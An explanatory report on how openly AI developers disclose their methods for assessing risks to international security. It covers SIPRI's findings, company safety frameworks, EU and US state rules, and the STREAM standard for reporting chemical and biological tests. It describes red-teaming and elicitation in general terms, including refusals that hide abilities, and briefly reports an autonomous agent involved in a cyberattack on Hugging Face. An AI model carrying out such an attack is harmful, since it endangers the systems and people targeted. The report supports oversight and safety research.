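# How openly AI companies report their methods for assessing risks to international peace and security

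## The risks, the tests and the call for openness

In November 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) built for civilian use can endanger international peace and security. Two SIPRI researchers and an official of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) wrote the report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). Their first recommendation to industry was that AI companies be more open about how they assess risks, especially about how far they rely on outside experts and on governments when they judge whether a model could help with political manipulation, cyberattacks or the development of weapons.

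The recommendation applies above all to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose general-purpose models answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and outsiders learn about the tests mostly from documents the companies write themselves. One is the safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level of danger. Another is the model report, also called a system card or model card, which comes out with a model and describes how the company tested it.

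### Why civilian AI is a security matter

Diplomats and scholars long treated AI and international security as a question about military systems, above all autonomous weapons. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, changed that. It is dual-use, meaning that a system built for a harmless purpose could also be used for harm its makers did not want. UNODA wrote in *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) that even work meant only for civilian ends can be used in disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks or terrorist operations.

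Boulanin and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many ordinary products, such as machetes and cars, are also used for violence. A decade ago, Toyota found that its pick-up trucks had become the Islamic State group's favourite vehicle. Boulanin and colleagues answer that AI lowers the skill and resources an attacker needs, lets attackers work on a much larger scale, and might open new ways of doing harm. The last claim is the most tentative, and they support it with a single experiment.

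Their political example is an AI-generated recording that surfaced in Slovakia days before the 2023 parliamentary election, during a period when parties should keep election matters out of the media. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He said it was fake, but it spread widely, and he lost to a Russia-friendly rival. Researchers still dispute whether the recording changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved in making it.

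The cyber example is more clear-cut. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to plan and carry out parts of an extortion campaign, including choosing which data to steal, setting the ransoms and drafting the threats. The evidence for weapons development is experimental. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that generative AI of the sort chemists use to discover drugs could design new toxic molecules. They published the general logic of the experiment but withheld the details, and AI companies now face roughly the same choice about what to publish from their own tests.

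International institutions have had trouble placing such cases. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, explains that the United Nations (UN) handles military and civilian AI separately. A civilian model used by a hostile group does not fit neatly into either category. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the General Assembly agreed to set up in 2025 cover only non-military uses.

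The Security Council met on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In September 2026 it heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which is known for sharing AI models openly, according to Reuters's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Two months later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring. He called for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

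### From threat model to decision

A risk assessment method covers every step from imagining a misuse to deciding whether to release a model. It starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, how, and with what result. An amateur working alone and a state laboratory need different kinds of help, so a test that suits one may be irrelevant to the other.

Boulanin and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to worry about models making it easier to acquire the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Biosecurity specialists are more likely to point to the attacker's intent, skills and money, and to past weapons programmes, which were difficult and expensive. If the specialists are right, testing what a model knows about biology covers only part of the danger.

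Once they have a threat model, testers pick a test that can stand in for the misuse. They must then work out which prompts, tools, time and model version will bring out the model's full ability, a problem called elicitation. Publicly released models normally refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals can hide an ability that a determined user might later find a way to reach. Testers may therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals.

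They compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has acknowledged that this level is hard to set. A company must decide, for instance, at what point a model "significantly" improves someone's capability to develop a biological weapon. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model as it stands, hold it back, or release it with filters on its answers, identity checks, limits on access or monitoring for misuse.

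Boulanin and colleagues describe two kinds of test that companies typically rely on. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score the same way for every model. For a weapons benchmark, specialists write questions and answers that range from undergraduate material to publicly available knowledge familiar only to experts. Companies develop these in-house or with independent researchers, and with governments when the subject requires classified knowledge.

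Software can mark a model's answers to a benchmark, and people can use the scores to compare models. But a benchmark is only as good as its questions, and it is a poor measure of how deep a model's knowledge goes. The score can also mislead if the company trained the model on data that included the questions and answers.

Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which experts, or another AI, try many approaches to draw harmful output from a model or get around its safeguards. The term comes from cybersecurity, where specialists stage attacks on a system to find its weak points. Companies value red-teaming because testers can adapt as they go and repeat the exercise to see whether a safeguard works.

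Red-teaming also takes a lot of time and people, and the results depend on who does it. OpenAI found while red-teaming GPT-4 that its experts varied in creativity, motivation and capability. The field has no shared standards for the work, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and experts with security clearance may not be free to use what they know. A red team also can't foresee every misuse. With GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI had looked for malware and misleading political content, but later found users producing spam for a dubious medical product and role-playing racist fantasies.

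An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, and the difference is the uplift. Boulanin and colleagues do not list such trials among the usual methods. Because a phrase like "significantly improve" is a claim about what people can do, an uplift trial tests whether a model meets the threshold more directly than a quiz for the model does.

### What a bare score leaves open

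Suppose a company announces that it has released a new model, which scored 62 per cent on a biology benchmark of 200 questions. A reader can learn very little from this. They can work out that the model earned 124 marks, and if the company gave an earlier model the same questions under the same conditions, they can also see whether scores are rising.

If 50 of the test's 200 questions had leaked into the training data and the model got all of those right, it answered only 74 of the other 150 correctly, or 49 per cent. Its overall score would then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar material.

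Elicitation can distort the figure in the other direction. Perhaps nothing leaked, but the model refused 40 questions and the testers marked each refusal as wrong. The model then answered 78 per cent of the questions it attempted correctly (124 of 160), and a helpful-only version might well match that rate on all 200. A published score of 62 per cent could therefore reflect an underlying ability of 49 or 78 per cent. If the company's threshold was 70, whether the model crossed it depends entirely on how refusals are handled, but a reader who does not know the threshold cannot tell that this matters.

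Unless the company also publishes its threat model, outsiders cannot tell whether these were the right questions. Textbook biology questions may be a fair test of how much a model could help an amateur but nearly useless for judging how much it would help a trained specialist. If the company does not publish its decision rule, outsiders also cannot tell whether the score affected the release. The score might have triggered new safeguards, been one of a dozen inputs, or reached managers after they had set the launch date.

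Companies would clear up most of this by reporting the number of refusals, the check for leaked questions, the threshold and the decision rule. They could do so without revealing any dangerous questions or answers.

### Open to whom

A company can disclose its method to several audiences. The widest is the public, which includes scientists who could check a test and people who might learn from it how to defeat a safeguard. A narrower audience is vetted researchers, who get access on conditions. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that companies let these researchers work with models without the safety restrictions. At the time of their report, companies' terms of use discouraged outsiders from red-teaming released models, or made it practically impossible.

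Other companies are a third audience, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly to serve them. Governments are the fourth, mainly through the national AI safety and security institutes that several states have founded since 2023. In SIPRI's closed-door talks, company representatives preferred to share information with other companies and government agencies rather than with the public.

A company that shows a government institute its entire biological test but publishes only one paragraph about it is open with the government but not with the public. This distinction matters when interpreting what industry leaders now request. At the Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also asked for secure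 channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about emerging threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models.

A company could support all of that and still tell the public very little. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face went further, suggesting that companies should have to share full records of what autonomous AI agents do. One such agent had been involved in a cyberattack on his company in July. He was talking more about incidents than about tests before release, but he had a much wider audience in mind.

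Governments also differ in their ability to assess a model, and many have neither the staff nor the equipment to do it themselves. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres said that countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A method that a company shows only to American or British officials is of no direct use to the government of Barbados.

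### How firm SIPRI's finding is

Boulanin and colleagues credit the largest companies with becoming more open, over the three years before the report, about the types of measures they take. But what each company published through the Frontier Model Forum, in its safety framework or on its website "remains very general", with few technical details on how the company judges, for example, whether a model could assist with CBRN weapons. An outsider could learn that a company red-teams its models, but much less about how it does so. The report also describes the major companies as "unevenly transparent" about how they manage risk.

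The finding rests on desk research and on meetings held between 2022 and 2025. There were seven dialogues that mixed industry, academia, government and civil society, two public panels, six closed-door roundtables with the private sector, five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with university faculty. More than 200 experts contributed, and a small group of them also answered a poll about which kinds of misuse worried them most. The companies consulted included Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

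Company representatives, who seldom discuss such matters on the record, spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their views. Readers therefore cannot match an opinion to a firm, which makes the findings harder to check. Companies reported that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse, but the evidence was their own word. The paper calls the Frontier Model Forum's briefs an important source, but they come from an association of the same companies whose openness is in question.

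The larger gap is that Boulanin and colleagues did not score the companies' documents against a common list. They do not rank the companies or count what each one leaves out, so "uneven" is an informed judgement rather than a measured result. In the yearbook chapter, Bruun and colleagues write that major companies had begun to consider the main risks in their internal evaluations, though not in a systematic or harmonised way. This is weak corroboration because two of the chapter's three authors co-wrote the 2025 report, which the chapter cites in support.

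## Written rules: company safety frameworks, international codes and laws

Many of the promises companies have made about openness date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September.

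Two of the Seoul commitments concern disclosure. The companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models. So when SIPRI called for more openness in 2025, many of the companies had already agreed to something very similar. But the commitments are voluntary, and the words "if at all" mean that a company that consults nobody can keep the second promise by saying so.

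### Five companies' frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two frameworks, one voluntary and one written to comply with the law, and the two do not cover the same risks. Anthropic's voluntary framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create a new kind of weapon. Footnotes specify that the team has millions of dollars, that the world has perhaps hundreds of such experts, and that the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

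This threat model is fairly clear, but a reader cannot find out which test result would put a model over either threshold. Anthropic admits that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide this. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or political manipulation. The separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published for California's new law does cover cyberattacks, along with CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them.

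Under its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracks persuasion. Its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for CBRN weapons. A model is in the middle weapons tier if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A model can reach the top cyber tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human involvement.

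OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but they contain no numbers. The company says it decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, so it presumably has numbers that it leaves out of the public text.

OpenAI openly acknowledges two gaps. It cannot fully study nuclear risk because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it concentrates on biological and chemical threats. It also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing beforehand.

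In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the older of its two documents, the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company contains, monitors and safeguards its models. No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December, so the published thresholds are ones OpenAI has already decided to replace.

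On paper, Google DeepMind goes further than either company on political misuse. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, lists thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, plus an exploratory one for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind therefore has at least a provisional threshold in each of the three domains. The weapons and cyber thresholds describe in words how much a model would help an attacker.

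The frameworks are often vague about who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every description of an attacker in the twelve published frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. In its weapons section, Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without saying what resources they have. Meta, which revised its framework that month, distinguishes weapon-makers of low, moderate and high skill. It also provides one of the few concrete measures for cyberattacks, based on finding things that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find.

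Zhang found no description of an attacker for xAI in either domain, or for Anthropic in the cyber domain. xAI did at one point set a numerical limit, in its August 2025 framework, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This measures how often the model refuses, not what it knows.

If a model solves a task only once in many tries, testers have to decide whether to give it five attempts or a hundred. Zhang explains that the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Magic, a small AI company, came closest to specifying this in its 2024 policy, which described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Most other frameworks are less specific, so outsiders cannot check whether the number of attempts was realistic.

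### Could the thresholds be more precise?

Companies could clearly set a measurable threshold for cyberattacks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, sets its cyber threshold at a model that succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Anyone who saw the test results could tell whether a model had crossed that threshold. METR warns that its example tiers are not official and that the safeguards paired with them may be inadequate. For harmful manipulation, the template has only a note that a measurable tier should be added. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore lack a political threshold partly because the science of measuring manipulation is not developed enough.

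Anthropic's experience is an argument against committing to numbers too early. Its first policy called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had relied on rough estimates in one domain, where its tests had not been designed to establish that margin, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that, by February 2026, ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

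These are good reasons for a company to keep revising its thresholds, but weaker reasons for it not to publish its current ones. OpenAI could publish this year's performance levels, then change them next year and explain why.

### What companies promise to publish

Anthropic makes the most detailed promises. It will publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models every three to six months. Each report will describe the threat models, the evidence from evaluations, the safeguards and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may remove material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and it says this list is not complete. It will disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many will be "very high-level".

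The Anthropic policy also gives an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy of the report. The reviewer publishes an assessment, including a view on whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a statement by a trusted outsider, that withheld material exists and is sound, is called an attestation. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism if they do not reveal confidential information.

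Anthropic must commission a review only if a report is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not judge its conclusions and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review. Because the second condition does not concern weapons, a report could leave out most of the biological testing of a less capable model without triggering a mandatory review. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold, but it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, so it is unclear whether reports on its current models now need a review.

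OpenAI's promises are shorter. In its Preparedness Framework, it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions to protect safety or intellectual property. In its governance framework, OpenAI adds that it will publish details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports at launch. It says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the fuller framework that the European rules call for.

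A company can disclose more about its risk assessments without making firmer commitments. When it introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) presented them as part of an effort to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the same revision, it dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if one careful company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Readers of the new policy can learn more about how Anthropic weighs risks, but they have less basis for predicting when it would pause.

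### How outsiders score the frameworks

The most thorough scoring so far comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, with supporting quotations and reasoning for each, so anyone can challenge a particular score.

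Overall scores ran from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting practices their peers already use, though they would still be a long way from the standard.

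| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including transparency | 20% | 75% |

Transparency is only one of six topics under governance, which also include audit and board oversight, so the governance figures measure openness only in part. The row on analysis, which covers thresholds and the levels of risk a company will accept, is more informative. Even the industry's best practices combined score only 39 per cent there. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

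Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a means for outsiders to hold it to account. They acknowledged that they scored only whether a commitment was in the text, not its quality or whether the company honoured it, and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Another caution is that the criteria follow a scheme proposed earlier in 2025 in a paper led by one of the study's co-authors. The ranking is also out of date, because Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks.

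A newer assessment suggests that the central weakness remained after the frameworks were rewritten. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. According to the index's summary, the fuller frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release.

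The grades average the opinions of experts who each chose how to weigh the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little. But the criticism of the thresholds matches what SaferAI found with a much more rigid method, and what the Future of Life Institute observed in 2025, that OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels had no clear link to particular tests. On information sharing, a broader category that also includes matters such as lobbying, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D.

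### The European Union: a binding Act and a voluntary Code

The EU AI Act applies to any company that has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model it offers in the EU. According to a METR (2026) guide for staff at AI companies, the European AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

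The Act's documentation rules mostly cover what companies tell officials. A developer must keep a technical file describing its evaluation methods, the results and any adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders. The AI Office can ask for the file and must keep it confidential. The developer must publish a summary of the model's training data, but not of the tests for dangerous abilities. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Act does not strictly require a safety framework either.

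The framework comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that neither the Code nor the European Commission's guidelines on the same rules are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta declined and must prove its compliance by other adequate means. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant here.

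Signatories to the Code must always examine four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The relevant measures, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), also call for scenarios for each risk and open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The Code is the only major rulebook that requires companies to consider political manipulation every time, which probably explains why the risk appears in OpenAI's compliance framework but not in its voluntary one. The AI Office will decide whether a tier that OpenAI has left empty is good enough.

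The Code requires companies to disclose their methods in detail, but mainly to the regulator. For each model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining how it ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities, with samples of the model's output. It must also attach any available reports from independent external evaluators, or justify not having used any. This information should allow officials to judge whether an evaluation score is meaningful.

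The public gets much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. METR's template words this duty as publishing summaries "as necessary", which a reluctant company could interpret very narrowly. The French company Mistral signed the Code, yet in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were still urging it to publish a full framework. Mistral may not have breached the Code, since it may have given the AI Office documents that nobody else has seen, but a company's signature does not guarantee that outsiders can read its full framework.

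### California, New York and Illinois

American states have adopted similar duties through a different process. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Anthropic similarly said, when it endorsed California's SB 53, that the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

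SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. METR's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the law covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. Stricter rules apply to those with high annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the revenue threshold at $500 million and estimates that five to eight companies are above it.

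Each of these large developers must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, uses assessments to decide on releases and involves third parties. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. This is the legal requirement that most clearly answers SIPRI's request for companies to reveal how far they rely on outsiders. But "extent" is vague, and the law does not require a company to say what the evaluators were allowed to test or whether they disagreed with the company's conclusions.

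Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send confidential summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. A company may redact trade secrets from its public documents, as well as anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law firm ZwillGen advised that legal teams would have to work out which parts of internal protocols or test results they could safely withhold, so lawyers will have a large say in how much of a company's methods the public sees.

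SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than the EU Code. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with CBRN weapons or a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. Election interference is not on the list, so a company can comply with the law without publishing anything on political manipulation.

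New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The governor agreed to sign it after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such requirement. The amended act largely follows California's law on what companies must publish and may redact.

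Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. But it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company tested a model in the way it described. For now, no American state requires anyone outside the company to confirm this, so readers have to take the company's account on trust.

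### International reporting schemes

In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which sets out expectations without legal force. It includes a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations identify and manage the risks of their AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which helped design the questionnaire, published the first 20 replies in April 2025. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises them.

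Many of the organisations described red-teaming, and those with highly capable models reported using capability thresholds. How much they disclosed depended on the audience. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. The OECD found the replies sometimes hard to compare, partly because the respondents ranged from frontier developers to small teams and research institutions. Some participants said that writing the report had helped their own departments coordinate.

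The participants also objected strongly to any ranking of the replies. They argued that it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. The worry is reasonable: a company that admits to a weak test will look worse than one that keeps quiet. But the objection also protects vague answers, since without comparison a company pays no price for giving one.

Government testing bodies set a higher standard. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (November 2024) lists six qualities of a good risk assessment. Two of these are that its methodology and results should be transparent "to the greatest extent possible", and that it should be documented well enough for independent evaluators to replicate and verify the work. The institutes allowed for limits to protect safety, privacy and commercial interests, and left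 each member free to adapt the approach. Companies were not parties to the statement.

### What a compliant company could leave out

The company in the earlier example reported a score of 62 per cent but gave no information about refusals, leaked questions, the threshold or the decision rule.

In California the company would have to explain its approach to thresholds and summarise the assessment and its result. It could report that the model remained below the level of concern on an internal biology benchmark and that one outside firm had taken part. On a plain reading of the law, that would probably be enough, and the company would not have to mention the refusals or the leaked questions. The framework would describe in general terms how the company makes release decisions, but the reader might not learn what role this score had played.

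Under the EU Code, the AI Office would receive most of the missing details, and the public would get at most a high-level description. A company that complied with the Act without signing the Code would not have to publish anything about the test. The Seoul commitments are broad enough to cover a full explanation, but their exceptions are just as broad, and each company decides for itself when they apply. The institutes' joint statement, which companies don't have to follow, is the only one of these texts that clearly calls for an account that would let someone else repeat the test.

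Laws and codes mostly guarantee that the public learns that a company tests, which risks it tests for and roughly what it concluded. Readers still depend on what companies choose to publish about how they test. Anthropic, for example, has promised to publish its threat models, evidence and reasoning, which goes beyond anything California requires. The legal duties are still worth having because, as Anthropic has argued, they stop companies from quietly abandoning their existing practices once models become more capable or competition gets fiercer.

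That protection depends on enforcement, and there is little record of it so far. California can fine companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague frameworks are harder to violate, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

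Companies can also change their rules before anyone tests them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from earlier commitments without a record of each revision and the reasons for it. Anthropic keeps a public changelog, and OpenAI promises one for material changes to its compliance framework.

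The most informative compliance check so far is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it reported several lapses. One round of evaluations had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. It now plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check only whether it followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

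## Model reports checked against a standard: chemical and biological weapons tests

It is easiest to check how much companies choose to publish about their tests when the tests concern chemical and biological weapons, because researchers have written a detailed standard for model reports in this area and compared real reports with it.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Most of them work at METR, Stanford University, GovAI (a research organisation) or SecureBio (a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and writes some of the tests AI companies use). They consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew on reporting checklists from older fields, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials.

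The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological topics, but not red-teaming or uplift trials. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat model the test addresses, which scores would matter, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, in what format, and who or what marked the answers |
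| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the company tested, with which safeguards on, and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, how uncertain they are, and how they change under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or another useful comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed |

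Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details. A report that meets the minimum "partially satisfies" the criterion and earns half a point. If it also gives all or most of the further details, it "satisfies" the criterion and earns a full point.

To meet the minimum for one criterion, a company must say whether a result on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justify them briefly and say whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A model that scored lower would very probably lack expert-level laboratory skills, since answering such questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score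 would be only weak evidence of danger, and the company would have to test further.

Companies can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they state in the report that they gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation. A company that only says a detail is too sensitive to publish gets no credit for it. Companies can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is.

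The information also has to be in the model report itself. If the scientists who designed a test published experts' scores elsewhere and the company does not repeat them, the report fails the criterion on experts' scores. STREAM measures only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a thorough account of a bad test. The company in the earlier example, which reported only a score of 62 per cent on 200 questions, would meet the criterion on the number of questions and few others.

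### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is the best baseline for judging later reports. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting. The companies published their reports before the standard existed, so they could not have been trying to meet it.

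These were among the most detailed reports available. Other developers had published nothing on their flagship models, or too little about these tests to compare. Google DeepMind's report was late. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics called this a breach of its public commitments. The report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June.

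Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately and gave written reasons. For lack of time, only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by vote. They scored each test on the first five categories and gave each report a single score for the last. Before finalising the results, they sent them to each company's safety team and considered any objections.

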